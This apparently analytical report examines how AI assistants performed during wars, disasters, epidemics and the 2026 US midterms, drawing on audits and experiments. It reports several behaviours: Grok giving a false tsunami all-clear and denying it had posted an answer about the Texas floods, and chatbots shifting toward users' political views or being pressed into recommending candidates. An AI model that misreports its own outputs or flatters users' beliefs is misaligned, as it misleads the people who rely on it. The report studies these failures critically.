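Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and that Full Fact had reached them through a channel for developers. It said the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. OpenAI also said the test did not reproduce the ordinary ChatGPT experience, and pointed out that the questions contained links to posts instead of the image or video files. A model that could not open the file may have had only the text around the picture, so some of these errors may be weak evidence of how well the models read images.

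### What caused the errors

The table sorts the main cases by their most likely cause. The sorting is approximate because nobody outside the companies can see how a model arrived at an answer.

| Cause | How it leads to a false answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Misread image | The model matches a picture to the wrong event, or can't tell a real one from a fake | Airport video, Minab school, Tehran fires, Bondi Beach |
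| Stale knowledge | The software does not search, so the model relies on old training data | Denials of Maduro's capture |
| Incomplete reporting | True reports make a false detail seem plausible | Fake video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv |
| False premise | The answer repeats an untrue claim in the question or post | Mallinson, Glasgow fire |
| Accommodation | The answer follows what the user seems to believe | No clear case |

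Accurate sources can lead a chatbot to a false answer. During the June 2025 war, users asked Grok about an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in an Iranian strike on Tel Aviv. Grok cited real coverage from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN and said the video appeared to be authentic. Iran had fired missiles at Israel, but those reports, and any others like them, could not establish that the video was real.

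Several errors had more than one cause. In the Glasgow case, the caption supplied a false location, the model failed to recognise the scene, and Grok's answer mentioned real reports of missile debris. The claims that Kirk was alive could have come from outdated training data or from the many posts that questioned his death.

### How often accommodation was to blame

Accommodation may have contributed to some of these errors, but it is not clearly the cause of any. The best evidence for it comes from ASL19, which describes an audit of five language models by Factnameh and Gazzetta. Some models resisted the framing of a question, while others mirrored it, adopting its vocabulary and its assumptions about cause and effect. ASL19 argues that Grok's answers follow the mirroring pattern. When users asked in English about a fake video of falling missiles, Grok called it real footage of Iranian strikes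 on Israel. When they asked in Arabic, it said the video was from Gaza.

Grok's inconsistent answers don't show that it was agreeing with users. Searches in two languages can return different pages, and random sampling alone can change an answer. To test whether Grok was agreeing with users, researchers would have to ask about the same video many times, with some questions implying that it was real and others that it was fake.

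Grok contradicted users in several cases, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly. It disagreed with the man who posted the airport video. Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'* reports that Grok kept calling the footage a "meme edit" after a user objected that Kirk had been shot in the neck. Grok also rejected Bier's correction about the fires in Tehran. It would have done better in the last two cases if it had yielded more easily, and in the Bondi Beach case a user's objection did lead it to the right answer.

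When Grok gave a clear verdict on posts in Wack and Warren's sample, it called 51.4% of them true, and the share was almost the same for posts about war and geopolitics, so it doesn't simply say yes to everything. Grok could still be accommodating users, because the question "is this true?" reveals little about what they believe. For a user who already doubts the post, "false" may be the agreeable answer.

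Most of the questions in this record were short and neutral, in Full Fact's case deliberately, so they gave the assistants little to accommodate. The record therefore suggests that accommodation was a minor cause of errors in public replies, but it is poor evidence about long private conversations in which frightened people explain what they suspect.

### Why so much of the evidence concerns Grok

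*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) points out that Grok's replies on X are public, whereas most people talk to other assistants in private. Researchers can collect hundreds of thousands of Grok's answers to real users, but for ChatGPT or Claude they must usually run their own tests or rely on screenshots. Grok's errors are therefore much more likely to come to light.

Publicity may not be the whole explanation, since Grok got about twice as many of Full Fact's listed claims wrong as any other system. But the others make mistakes too. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on false claims in the news and found that they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time.

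A public reply may reach few people. In Bobek and colleagues' sample of 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025, the median reply had been displayed 44 times and had no likes or reposts, so a typical wrong answer would have misled the person who asked and perhaps a few others. The errors about Mallinson, the Bondi Beach survivor and the girl in Gaza did more damage because users repeated the accusations to much larger audiences. The documented consequences in these cases were false accusations and doubts about real pictures, rather than people fleeing or turning to violence because of what a chatbot told them.

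## Could assistants cause panic in a disaster or epidemic?

Assistants are unlikely to set off a mass panic, because people rarely panic even in real danger. More often they wait too long to act, so an assistant that wrongly tells people they are safe may do as much harm as one that raises a false alarm. Assistants could more plausibly contribute to a rush to buy fuel, withdraw cash or leave town, which looks like panic even though each person is acting sensibly.

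### What people do in disasters

Quarantelli (2001), in *The Sociology of Panic*, distinguishes two common meanings of "panic". One is extreme and groundless fear, and the other is flight in which people abandon ordinary social rules, as when parents leave young children behind to save themselves. Such flight is very rare, usually involves a handful of people and is soon over. Clarke (2002), in *Panic*, quotes Quarantelli as recalling only "a very few marginal instances" in nearly 700 field studies.

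According to *Common Misconceptions about Disasters*, people usually panic only when they expect to be trapped in a confined space, see the escape routes closing, believe that flight is the only way to survive and have nobody to help them. Someone reading an assistant's alarming answer at home meets few of these conditions.

Two radio programmes come close to testing what happens when one false message reaches a whole population. The first was the 1938 American drama about an invasion from Mars. Only about 12% of its audience thought it might be real news, and the famous stories of people fleeing came from newspapers. The second was a Swedish station's fictional news report of a nuclear accident. Within an hour, other media were describing widespread panic, but a systematic survey found that fewer than 10% of listeners had believed the report and fewer than 1% had acted on it, and it found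 nobody who had fled.

At the Swedish rates, a false alarm that reached a million users would convince fewer than 100,000 and lead fewer than 10,000 to act, and some of those might only phone a relative. Assistants might be more persuasive than radio, since they can answer a person's questions about her own street and will repeat the answer if she asks again.

Delay is a more common danger than panic. In 1977 a fire at a Kentucky supper club killed 165 people. Clarke describes guests filing calmly towards the exits, and argues that more would have survived if they had felt a sense of urgency sooner. *Understanding mass panic and other collective responses to threat and disaster* (2005) finds that people typically seek out familiar people and places before they flee, sometimes for so long that it threatens their survival. They also tend to check a warning with someone else before acting on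 it. A growing number may check with an assistant, and a falsely calm answer would prolong an already dangerous delay.

### Why rumours grow

In 1947 the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman proposed that the amount of rumour in circulation varies with the importance of the subject multiplied by the ambiguity of the evidence, so there should be no rumour if either is zero. The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani argued in 1966 that rumours are a kind of improvised news that people put together when they get less information than they need from official channels.

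Disasters involve high levels of both of Allport and Postman's factors. Amber Silver, a professor of emergency management, makes a similar point about urgency and uncertainty, quoted in *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation* (Bittle, 2026). An assistant with good information reduces the ambiguity. If it has none, it can say so, which leaves the user free to look elsewhere, including among the rumours. It can also guess, which satisfies the demand for news but may give the user false information.

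### Rushes in which everyone is sensible

Suppose drivers have 50-litre tanks and refill every ten days, when a quarter of the fuel is left. Each buys 37.5 litres at a time, or 3.75 litres a day on average. The average tank is 18.75 litres short of full, so if everyone tops up today, stations must supply five days' worth of normal sales. If they hold only three days' worth, they will run dry once half of drivers top up, because those drivers take two and a half days' worth and the other half still buy their usual half a day's worth. A driver who expects half of the others to top up should do so too, even if she knows the original rumour of a shortage was false.

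Bank runs follow the same logic, which the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig set out in 1983. A bank has lent out most of its deposits and cannot repay everyone at once, so anyone who expects other customers to withdraw their money does best to withdraw first. People in an information cascade copy others because they think those others know something, but people in a run act on what they expect others to do, so disproving the rumour may not stop them.

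An assistant could start such a rush without saying anything false. "The stations may run out if enough people fill up" is a correct answer to one worried driver, but it could become self-fulfilling if half the city receives it. SHP Online's *Far from the madding crowd* describes how media reports of panic-buying at petrol stations led to more of it, since people who expect others to be selfish have a reason to be selfish themselves. It also criticizes "don't panic" as advice that is neither informative nor practical. Drivers would learn more from being told how much fuel is in stock and when the next delivery is due, if the assistant has reliable figures.

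### A tsunami warning that Grok said was over

On 29 July 2025 an earthquake of magnitude 8.8 struck off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula, and the authorities issued a tsunami warning for Hawaii at 2:43 p.m. local time. Grok repeatedly told X users that the warning had ended, according to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025). In one post it said the warning had been cancelled at 3:23 p.m. "after data showed no significant waves" and that Hawaii was safe. The waves did not arrive until the evening, and the warning stayed in force until after 10:30 p.m. Four minutes after that post, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way.

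Users also reported that Google's AI summaries contained wrong information about warnings, although one critic had added "+ai" to a search to make a summary appear. Google replied that its search results update quickly and that it was now showing a dedicated alert.

The tsunami did no major damage in Hawaii, and there is no documented case of someone who stayed in danger because of a chatbot. The main problem on the roads was that too many people left. AP's *'Over-evacuation' may have prompted traffic problems before tsunami hit Hawaii, officials say* (2025) reports that officials thought people who were already safe may have caused the traffic jams by evacuating. One man drove away from his 31st-floor apartment. Civil Beat's *Hawaiʻi evacuates coastal areas amid tsunami warning* (2025) describes bumper-to-bumper traffic near a Honolulu shopping centre by 3:30 p.m., with many drivers heading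 for a car park inside the evacuation zone.

Even the traffic jams during Hawaiʻi's 2025 tsunami evacuation did not amount to panic. A driver quoted in iNFOnews.ca's *People had hours before the tsunami hit Hawaii* (2025) heard no car horns. On Hawaiʻi Island, most motorists were out of the danger zone before the first waves were due at 7:17 p.m., according to Big Island Now's *Hawai‘i County escapes a disaster, but lessons can be learned* (2025). With less time, the jams and Grok's false all-clear could both have been deadly.

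### Tests of false reassurance

There are few good records of what assistants told people in other recent disasters, because most conversations are private. After flash floods killed more than 100 people in Texas in July 2025, Grok blamed President Trump's cuts to the weather agencies, then denied having posted that answer. ChatGPT rejected the claim that the cuts were to blame. Grok also correctly rejected a rumour that cloud seeding had caused the floods. These answers were about blame and would not have helped anyone decide whether to leave.

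Fadurudeen (2026) studied that kind of advice in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*. The idea came from an incident in Tucson, Arizona, when an assistant with no access to official alerts said none were active during a flash flood warning. Fadurudeen saved 69 cases with real US weather alerts and 32 with none, all from October 2026, and tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on them under different conditions. An answer counted as false reassurance if it denied an alert or a hazard while an alert was active.

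| What the model was given | False reassurance during alerts | Any alarm when there was no alert | Moderate or greater alarm when there was no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alert data, neutral instructions | 37.7% | 96.9% | 46.9% |
| No alert data, instructions to admit this | 44.9% | 100% | 46.9% |
| Alert data, neutral instructions | 0% | 87.5% | 3.1% |
| Alert data, the product's full instructions | 0% | 0% | 0% |

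Without alert data, the model often expressed too little concern when there was danger and too much when there was none. It described calm conditions or said there was no immediate threat, but never stated outright that no alert existed. Telling it to say that it had no access to alerts did not reduce false reassurance. The difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance.

Alert data removed the false reassurance but not the false alarms. A model that raised some alarm on 87.5% of quiet days would do so about 311 times a year in a place with 355 such days. Most of the false alarms were minor, and research is mixed on whether people learn to ignore warnings after false alarms. Fadurudeen cites a survey of 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States which found that fears of this effect may be exaggerated.

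The test was small, and Fadurudeen built the product and labelled the answers. In the first round of labelling, 9.1% of the full product's answers counted as false reassurance. The figure fell to zero under a more detailed scheme, but Fadurudeen wrote that scheme after seeing the first result, so the zero is less certain than the large difference that alert data made. The sample also had almost no tornado or hurricane alerts.

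The model received each case only once under each condition, so the 37.7% could mean either that about four in ten users are falsely reassured everywhere or that nearly all users are falsely reassured in about four places in ten. The second is more likely for this product, which runs the model at its least random setting.

Fadurudeen also found that ten "tsunami warnings" in an early version of the data were test messages that the product had not filtered out. The US weather service sends such tests nationwide, so an assistant that treated one as real could alarm users across the country at once.

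General knowledge about disasters seems to be a smaller problem. In *DisastQA* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro answered about 87% to 96% of questions correctly without added evidence, depending on the type of disaster. *AI4Fire* (2026) notes that fire agencies have begun using chatbots to answer the public. Like Fadurudeen, it found that live data helps. Access to a wildfire database raised the accuracy of the main models it tested on database questions from at most 16% to at least 88.5%. But none of these models forecast fires better than a simple rule that assumes conditions will stay the same.

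### False damage reports that many models share

Rescue workers may also rely on models, and a model's error could then affect people who never use an assistant. In *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) showed 27 models satellite images from 43 disasters and asked whether any buildings were damaged. Some requests also named a place but didn't mention a disaster.

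| Place named in the request | Intact scenes reported as damaged | Damaged scenes correctly reported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 68.5% |
| The place shown, site of a disaster | 12.6% | 72.7% |
| Another place, with no well-known disaster | 2.5% | 54.5% |

Naming the disaster site increased false alarms in 24 of the 27 models, which came from many companies. Training data about past disasters appears to be the common cause, because the effect was larger for events the models had more information about. In a simulated decision, models had to send one rescue team to either an intact site or a damaged one. They chose the intact site 10.6 percentage points more often when it, rather than the damaged site, had the disaster-linked name.

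The bias disappeared in open models for recent disasters that they did not recognise. In a new emergency, it would therefore matter most where an earlier disaster is well known. In a town with no such history, the risk is the opposite: models will miss real damage, and a second model would often miss it too.

### How rumours slow relief work

Rumours, spread mainly on social media, have already disrupted relief work. After Hurricane Helene struck the south-eastern United States in 2024, a false rumour claimed that officials planned to seize a destroyed town and bulldoze the bodies. The Week's *Are climate conspiracy theories undermining disaster response?* reports that threats forced federal workers to pause their work, and that some people refused help because of what they had heard. Bittle describes a similar rumour after the 2023 fires on the Hawaiian island of Maui, which claimed that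 FEMA, the US emergency agency, would take the homes of people who applied for aid.

Answering rumours also takes staff time when there is none to spare. *After the Flood Came the Lies* (Long, 2026) recounts that emergency operators in one North Carolina county received more than 500 missing-person requests within hours of Helene. The county had to ask its public transit director to answer phones, deal with reporters and tell residents where to find supplies.

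Bittle lists generative AI among the reasons the problem has grown, but calls it a "little-understood" source of information. The rumours about Helene and Maui spread through people's posts, and there is no evidence that assistants caused the delays. Social media also reaches far more people than a typical public chatbot reply. After the Kamchatka earthquake, a mislabelled video of waves in South Africa drew over 15 million views, according to AAP's *Tsunami images test truth after Russian earthquake*. Elmas (2025), in *PNG social media account sharing fake tsunami footage made with AI*, describes another video, made from AI-generated clips, that drew more than 11 million views.

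A rumour that attracts attention may convince few people. In November 2026, after several technology outages and a nationwide halt to flights, posts urged Americans to store enough supplies to live off the grid for 90 days. The posts described a routine test of the emergency alert system as further evidence of a coming catastrophe. FEMA denied any "secret emergency". In Raw Story's *'Secret emergency' doomsday rumors send Trump officials scrambling* (2026), the political scientist Joseph Uscinski warns against reading viral posts as a sign that public beliefs have changed.

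### Epidemics

No epidemic on the scale of COVID-19 has yet coincided with mass use of assistants. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, almost three years after the disease emerged, and the World Health Organization ended the international emergency in May 2023. Smaller outbreaks have occurred since, such as measles in North America in 2025, but measles is a familiar disease with a well-studied vaccine.

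Unlike a tsunami or a fire, an epidemic consists of many incidents spread over months and across the world (Social Science Space, *Looking at Emergencies and Disasters During COVID*, 2020). Developers would have more time to correct a shared mistake, but users would also have more time for long conversations in which an assistant's agreement can strengthen a false belief.

Tests on vaccine questions are weak evidence of how assistants would handle a new disease. In February 2025, researchers asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok ten questions on each of five health topics, including vaccines. They designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, so error rates would probably be lower for ordinary questions (BMJ Future Health, 2026). Ten questions per topic is also a small sample, so a chatbot that got all ten right could still plausibly be wrong about a quarter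 of the time on similar questions.

With a new disease, correct advice can change within weeks. In early 2020, US health officials advised healthy people against wearing masks, then recommended cloth masks at the beginning of April. An assistant whose training data ended in March 2020 and that did not search the web would have given the old advice to everyone who asked. The same fault led ChatGPT to deny the capture of Maduro, but a user who asks about masks is less likely to notice that the answer is out of date.

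### When everyone gets the same advice

Identical advice can do harm even if it is correct for each person who receives it. Suppose 6,000 cars have to leave a town by two equally long roads that can each carry 1,500 cars an hour. An assistant tells every driver to take the northern road, which is empty when the first driver asks. The table also shows what happens if 3,000 drivers who were already safe decide to leave as well.

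| Cars leaving | Split evenly between the roads | All on the northern road |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| 9,000 | 3 hours | 6 hours |

Navigation apps are the nearest precedent. During wildfires in Los Angeles in December 2017, police asked drivers not to use them, because they were directing people onto empty streets in neighbourhoods that were on fire. The apps detected that the streets were empty, but not that fire was the reason. Because they measure traffic, they can at least redirect drivers as a road fills up. An assistant that takes its route from a web page has no traffic data and no count of the other drivers it has sent the same way.

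More specific advice could reduce congestion. In Hawaii, the same phone alert went to people in very different situations. An assistant that knew the man's address and floor could have told him to stay where he was.

Shopping advice raises the same problem. If a pharmacy chain normally sells 1,000 packets of a medicine a day in a city of 500,000 households, and an assistant's advice leads 4% of those households to buy one packet each, the chain needs 20,000 extra packets at once, or 20 days' stock. In March 2020, a rush for the drug hydroxychloroquine, which later trials found did not help COVID-19 patients, left people with lupus struggling to get a medicine they needed. That rush happened without assistants, but they could make another one more likely if millions of people asked what to buy and got the same short list.

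### When assistants stop working

Assistants can also fail everyone at once by becoming unavailable. A disaster in one city is unlikely to overload a large service, because two million residents are only about 0.2% of ChatGPT's weekly users. A war or pandemic that alarmed people worldwide could increase demand far more, and nobody outside the companies that run these services knows how much spare capacity they have.

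Local damage is a more likely cause. Helene brought down mobile phone towers and cut power in western North Carolina, which would have left many residents unable to reach any assistant. Different assistants can also depend on the same internet infrastructure. In November 2025, a fault at the network company Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT, Claude and X.

A service can also fail on the hardest questions while answering others normally. Fadurudeen's product returned no guidance in three of the 69 alert cases, probably because it limited the length of the model's answers and complicated alerts needed almost all of that length. People facing several hazards at once may therefore be the most likely to get no answer.

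Users can see when an assistant is down, whereas a false all-clear looks like any other answer. During an outage, they can turn to a radio, a neighbour or an official website, if these still work and people remember to use them. But an unexplained outage also leaves people unsure what is happening, which helps rumours spread. The doomsday posts of November 2026 treated ordinary technical faults as signs of a coordinated attack.

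## Could assistants inflame a contested election or radicalise voters?

Assistants gave some voters wrong deadlines and rules before the US midterms of November 2026, but they usually rejected well-known false claims of election fraud. They were less reliable on a new rumour about a vote count, at least until corrections appeared online. In experiments, agreeable chatbots made people's political views more extreme, though other research suggests that ordinary chatbots steer people away from the extremes. None of this research measured violence.

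### Wrong answers about how to vote

In October 2026 the consulting firm Dewey Square Group, working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), put voters' questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Perplexity and two AI features in Google Search. NPR published the results the day before the election, in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Errors that could make someone skip a required step or turn up on the wrong day appeared in 5.9% of answers.

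Error rates differed greatly between the systems. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. If all seven systems answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%, and most of the errors came from Claude and Copilot. A voter who switched from Claude to ChatGPT would have cut her risk of getting wrong or outdated information by more than two-thirds. But people who use the same product can still share an error. Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, and everyone who received that answer could have missed the same deadline.

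Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that the researchers had run some of their tests through a developer interface, where some safeguards may not have been active. IFPG said it had compared that interface with the Claude website and found similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. OpenAI objected mainly to a separate test, in which NPR pressed chatbots to recommend candidates, and said most voters do not use ChatGPT that way.

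An earlier audit found a similar error rate. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models in June for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation. They asked about voting in ten states, chosen partly because the rules had recently changed or were in dispute. In English, 12% of answers were wrong or outdated, and another 16% were unclear or left out something a voter needed. In Spanish, 18% were wrong or outdated.

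Some of these errors were correlated across companies. Arizona voters whose ballot signature does not match the one on file have a few days to confirm their identity. Five of the six models gave the old deadline of five business days after the election, but for 2026 the law allows five calendar days. A voter who trusted them would have thought she had until Tuesday 10 November, two days after the real deadline of Sunday 8 November. In Pennsylvania, a court ruled in 2025 that a missing or wrong date on the envelope could not invalidate a postal ballot, but all six models gave the opposite answer in at least one language.

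De la Fuente and colleagues attribute the Arizona pattern to a shared lack of current, easily found information. If they are right, switching assistants would rarely have helped, but a clearer official web page might have corrected several at once. In Ohio, by contrast, the models' accuracy ranged from 30% to 83%, which suggests that some handled complicated rules much better than others.

The number of voters affected is hard to estimate. In Pew's October survey, 8% of US adults, or about 21 million people, were using chatbots for information about the midterms. If each had asked one question about how to vote, an error rate of 5.9% would have produced more than a million misleading answers. The true number was probably much lower, because many people ask about candidates instead, and ChatGPT, the most widely used assistant, was more accurate than average. Some voters would also have checked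 the answer or already known it.

### Why Forum AI found a 90% failure rate

In May 2026 the company Forum AI published a much more alarming number after putting 3,136 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its *Introducing NewsBench* says a question about the midterms has a 90% chance of getting a materially flawed answer. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, a newsletter by one of Forum AI's experts, turned this into a headline that the tools are "wrong 90% of the time".

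That headline misrepresents the study, in which an answer failed if it had a factual error, a partisan lean or a poor source. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error. Another 54% or so had no factual error but failed because of their lean or their sources.

Even 36% is well above IFPG's 13.9%, partly because the questions were different. IFPG's figure covers voting logistics, whereas Forum AI also asked about opinion polls, the economy and the war with Iran. An answer full of dates and figures has more chances to contain a mistake, and one mistake was enough to count against it. Forum AI's average also includes Grok, which IFPG did not test. Across all topics, Forum AI found errors in 9% of ChatGPT's answers, 25% of Gemini's, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's. The figures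 for ChatGPT and Claude are fairly close to IFPG's.

Accuracy seems to be improving. In early 2024, experts judged about half of chatbots' answers to voters' questions inaccurate, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. States United's *AI and Elections* found improvement in ChatGPT and Google's AI before the midterms, though their answers were still incomplete and inconsistent. Smaller elections may get less attention from developers. In a test by the British think tank Demos, described by Anchor Change, AI services gave misinformation in response to 34% of questions about three Scottish constituencies. The misinformation included invented scandals and false claims that voters needed identification.

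### A one-minute gap in the Los Angeles count

False information about voting rules does harm before polling day, but a false claim about the count can lead people to reject the result. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes the best-documented recent example of such a claim, from the Los Angeles mayoral primary of 2 June 2026.

On the night of 3 June, the Associated Press's automated feed added new votes in two steps. It first added about 24,000 votes for a group of candidates that included the incumbent, Karen Bass. Sixty seconds later it updated the group that included Spencer Pratt, a conservative challenger. Pratt received 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than Bass. But someone had taken a screenshot between the updates, and posts then claimed that Pratt had received none of 24,000 new votes. One post, which said that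 doors needed to be "kicked in", drew 4.6 million views.

Grok first called the result anomalous but added that the data might be incomplete. It rejected the claim only after it could retrieve corrections. An AI tool that drafts community notes on X made a clearer mistake. It confirmed that the screenshot was real, then wrote that results showed a batch in which Pratt had gained no votes. As with the fake video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, a true report made a false claim look plausible. The tool later corrected its draft.

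DiResta found 60 proposed notes on 29 posts that had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one correctly said that the claim was false, but X showed none of them because raters from opposing camps did not agree on them. Grok had quickly cited the note on the fake airport video in 2025, but this time it had no note to cite.

People, rather than assistants, started this rumour and did most to spread it. Elon Musk and a member of Congress amplified it, and it eventually reached President Trump. Grok's early hedging may have made some users more suspicious, and at least one proposed note cited Grok as proof of the claim. But DiResta does not count Grok's answers, and nobody has published what ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini told people who asked them in private.

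### Old fraud claims and new ones

Assistants do much better with familiar claims. De la Fuente and colleagues also asked leading questions based on false or misleading claims about elections. The models refuted the claim in 91% of their English answers, affirmed it in 1%, and were ambiguous in most of the rest. They did best on specific past allegations, which journalists had already investigated. They were less firm on vaguer subjects, and five of the six models failed to refute the claim in a question about the mass collection of other people's ballots in North Carolina.

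In a tougher test by the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, researchers posed as people who sympathised with election conspiracy theories and kept questioning the chatbots' answers. Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, explains in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that every chatbot disputed every theory. But half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, which could give a suspicious reader a reason to dismiss the rest. The chatbots were also poor at recognising AI-generated images, even ones they had made themselves.

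Norden expects this resistance to carry over to new rumours, because they tend to repeat old themes, such as ballots that suddenly appear after the polls close. The Los Angeles case only partly supports this. Recognising the familiar theme could have made an assistant cautious, but it could not have worked out from past elections that a data feed had updated one group of candidates a minute before another. Until someone explained the gap, an assistant could say only that a partial update might be misleading.

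Once reporters have covered an event, assistants can often answer questions about it the same day. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a test of six chatbots on 2,100 questions about that day's news, in which many scored above 90% on multiple-choice questions. The dangerous period is probably after a misleading number appears and before anyone has explained it.

No comparable record has appeared for the nights after the midterms of 3 November. IFPG's published results come from October and the other audits are earlier, so none covers claims about who won. It is mildly reassuring that no failure has become well known, but most conversations with assistants are private, and a detailed study of election-night answers could take months.

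OpenAI had planned to show live vote counts from the Associated Press in ChatGPT on election night, according to Anchor Change. That is much safer than letting a model guess from social media posts, but the Los Angeles rumour began with an Associated Press feed. If an assistant displayed a feed with a similar gap, everyone who asked during that minute would see the same misleading total, and screenshots of it would still circulate after the correction.

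### What counts as radicalisation

Radicalisation, as defined earlier, is a lasting shift towards extreme views or acceptance of violence. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko distinguish radical opinions from radical action, because most people with radical opinions never act on them, and some people who commit political violence do not hold especially radical opinions. A study of attitudes can therefore show radicalisation of opinion but not of action, and only if the change lasts.

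*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues) reports three experiments with 3,285 people in the United States. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 people had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot told to validate their views, another with one told to question them, and a third with one given no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. Participants rated their views and their certainty before and after the conversation. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

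Agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and certain, and disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. Yet participants thought the agreeable chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. People whose assistants reinforce their suspicions may therefore see no reason to discount what the assistants say.

The direction of these effects is clearer than their practical importance. The first experiment had about 270 people in each group, which gave the researchers a good chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, and probably an even smaller one because they measured everyone twice. A statistically significant shift of that size could move someone only slightly along a scale, and it wouldn't show how that person will feel a month later.

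The third experiment used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini to test the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots gave facts that supported or opposed the participant's view, while others only expressed agreement or disagreement. One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on how extreme and certain participants' views were, whereas validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This supports the earlier suggestion that an answer's tone is a poor guide to the harm it will do.

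The closest evidence on longer use comes from personal advice. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people, most of whom talked to an assigned AI every other day about subjects such as relationships and careers. Those with a sycophantic AI did not become significantly more certain of their views than those with a neutral one, and certainty did not build up over the three weeks. This is some reason to doubt that the effects of single conversations keep growing. But the finding may not apply to a disputed election, which involves opposing parties in a way that a person's career plans do not.

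### Different answers for different voters

Rathje and colleagues told their chatbots to agree, but *AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots adapt to a user's politics without being told to. A DeepSeek model played users with five political identities, from the far left to the far right, and three conversational styles. These simulated users never stated their ideology outright, but they argued for their views on immigration, elections and vaccines and tried to persuade the chatbot. The researchers ran each combination 100 times with GPT-4o, an older model behind ChatGPT, and repeated the test with Grok.

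The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. After the conversations, the researchers asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. The table gives approximate results from the paper's supplement.

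| Simulated user | ChatGPT flatly rejected the claim | Grok flatly rejected the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Far right | 60–70% | 65% |
| Liberal | Over 85% | 75% |

The softer answers usually acknowledged "concerns" or "allegations" before saying that investigations had found no evidence. A suspicious user could easily read these answers as leaving the question open, though they were not false. ChatGPT's answers on whether vaccines do more harm than good did not vary with the user's politics. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that chatbots adapt where a question leaves room to hedge. Many questions would leave such room in the first days after a close election, with recounts under way.

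This is compatible with the Brennan Center's finding that chatbots disputed every conspiracy theory, because the two studies measured different things. The simulated right-wing users argued that questioning elections is a legitimate democratic act, and the more moderate ones argued that voter identification is a reasonable safeguard. A chatbot can agree with either argument without endorsing a false claim. Norden also says that chatbots often praised users' patriotism while refuting them, and Bisbee and colleagues would count some of that praise as pandering. The Brennan Center published its results in August 2026, so it may also have tested newer models than GPT-4o.

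Simulated users are also more persistent than most real ones. The DeepSeek model was instructed to persuade, and it also judged whether it had succeeded. But chatbots have accommodated users' views in tests with much shorter questions too. Forum AI gave chatbots one statement that voter identification laws protect democracy and another that they threaten it. ChatGPT agreed with both, and Grok took the right-wing position both times. Claude and Gemini engaged with both without taking a side.

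In NPR's test, a reporter posed as liberal, conservative and independent voters in New York. All five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates. After two or three prompts, including a claim to be in a hurry, all but Gemini gave the liberal and conservative voters lists that suited their stated preferences. This is arguably what the user asked for, but it means two neighbours can ask the same assistant about the same race and get different recommendations. Anthropic said that such requests appeared in only about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in one September week.

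### Opposing camps and shared errors

An assistant that tells everyone the same falsehood moves the whole public in one direction, but an assistant that accommodates its users in a divided country moves the two sides in opposite directions. The table extends the earlier example, in which 0 is what the evidence supports. Camp A, which believes the election was stolen, starts at 0.4, and camp B, which dismisses even real irregularities, starts at −0.4. Each person moves halfway towards the answer they receive.

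| Answers the camps receive | Camp A ends at | Camp B ends at | Gap between camps | Average belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Accurate (0 for both) | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| The same error (0.12 for both) | 0.26 | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Mild accommodation (0.12 and −0.12) | 0.26 | −0.26 | 0.52 | 0 |
| One-sided facts (0.60 and −0.60) | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |

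The shared error shifts the average belief but leaves the gap between the camps the same as accurate answers would. With accommodation, the gap is larger than it would be with accurate answers, though the average doesn't change. Mild accommodation still narrows the initial gap, because each answer is less extreme than the user's own view. The camps end up further apart than they started only if the answers are more extreme than the users' views, as they can be when assistants give one-sided facts.

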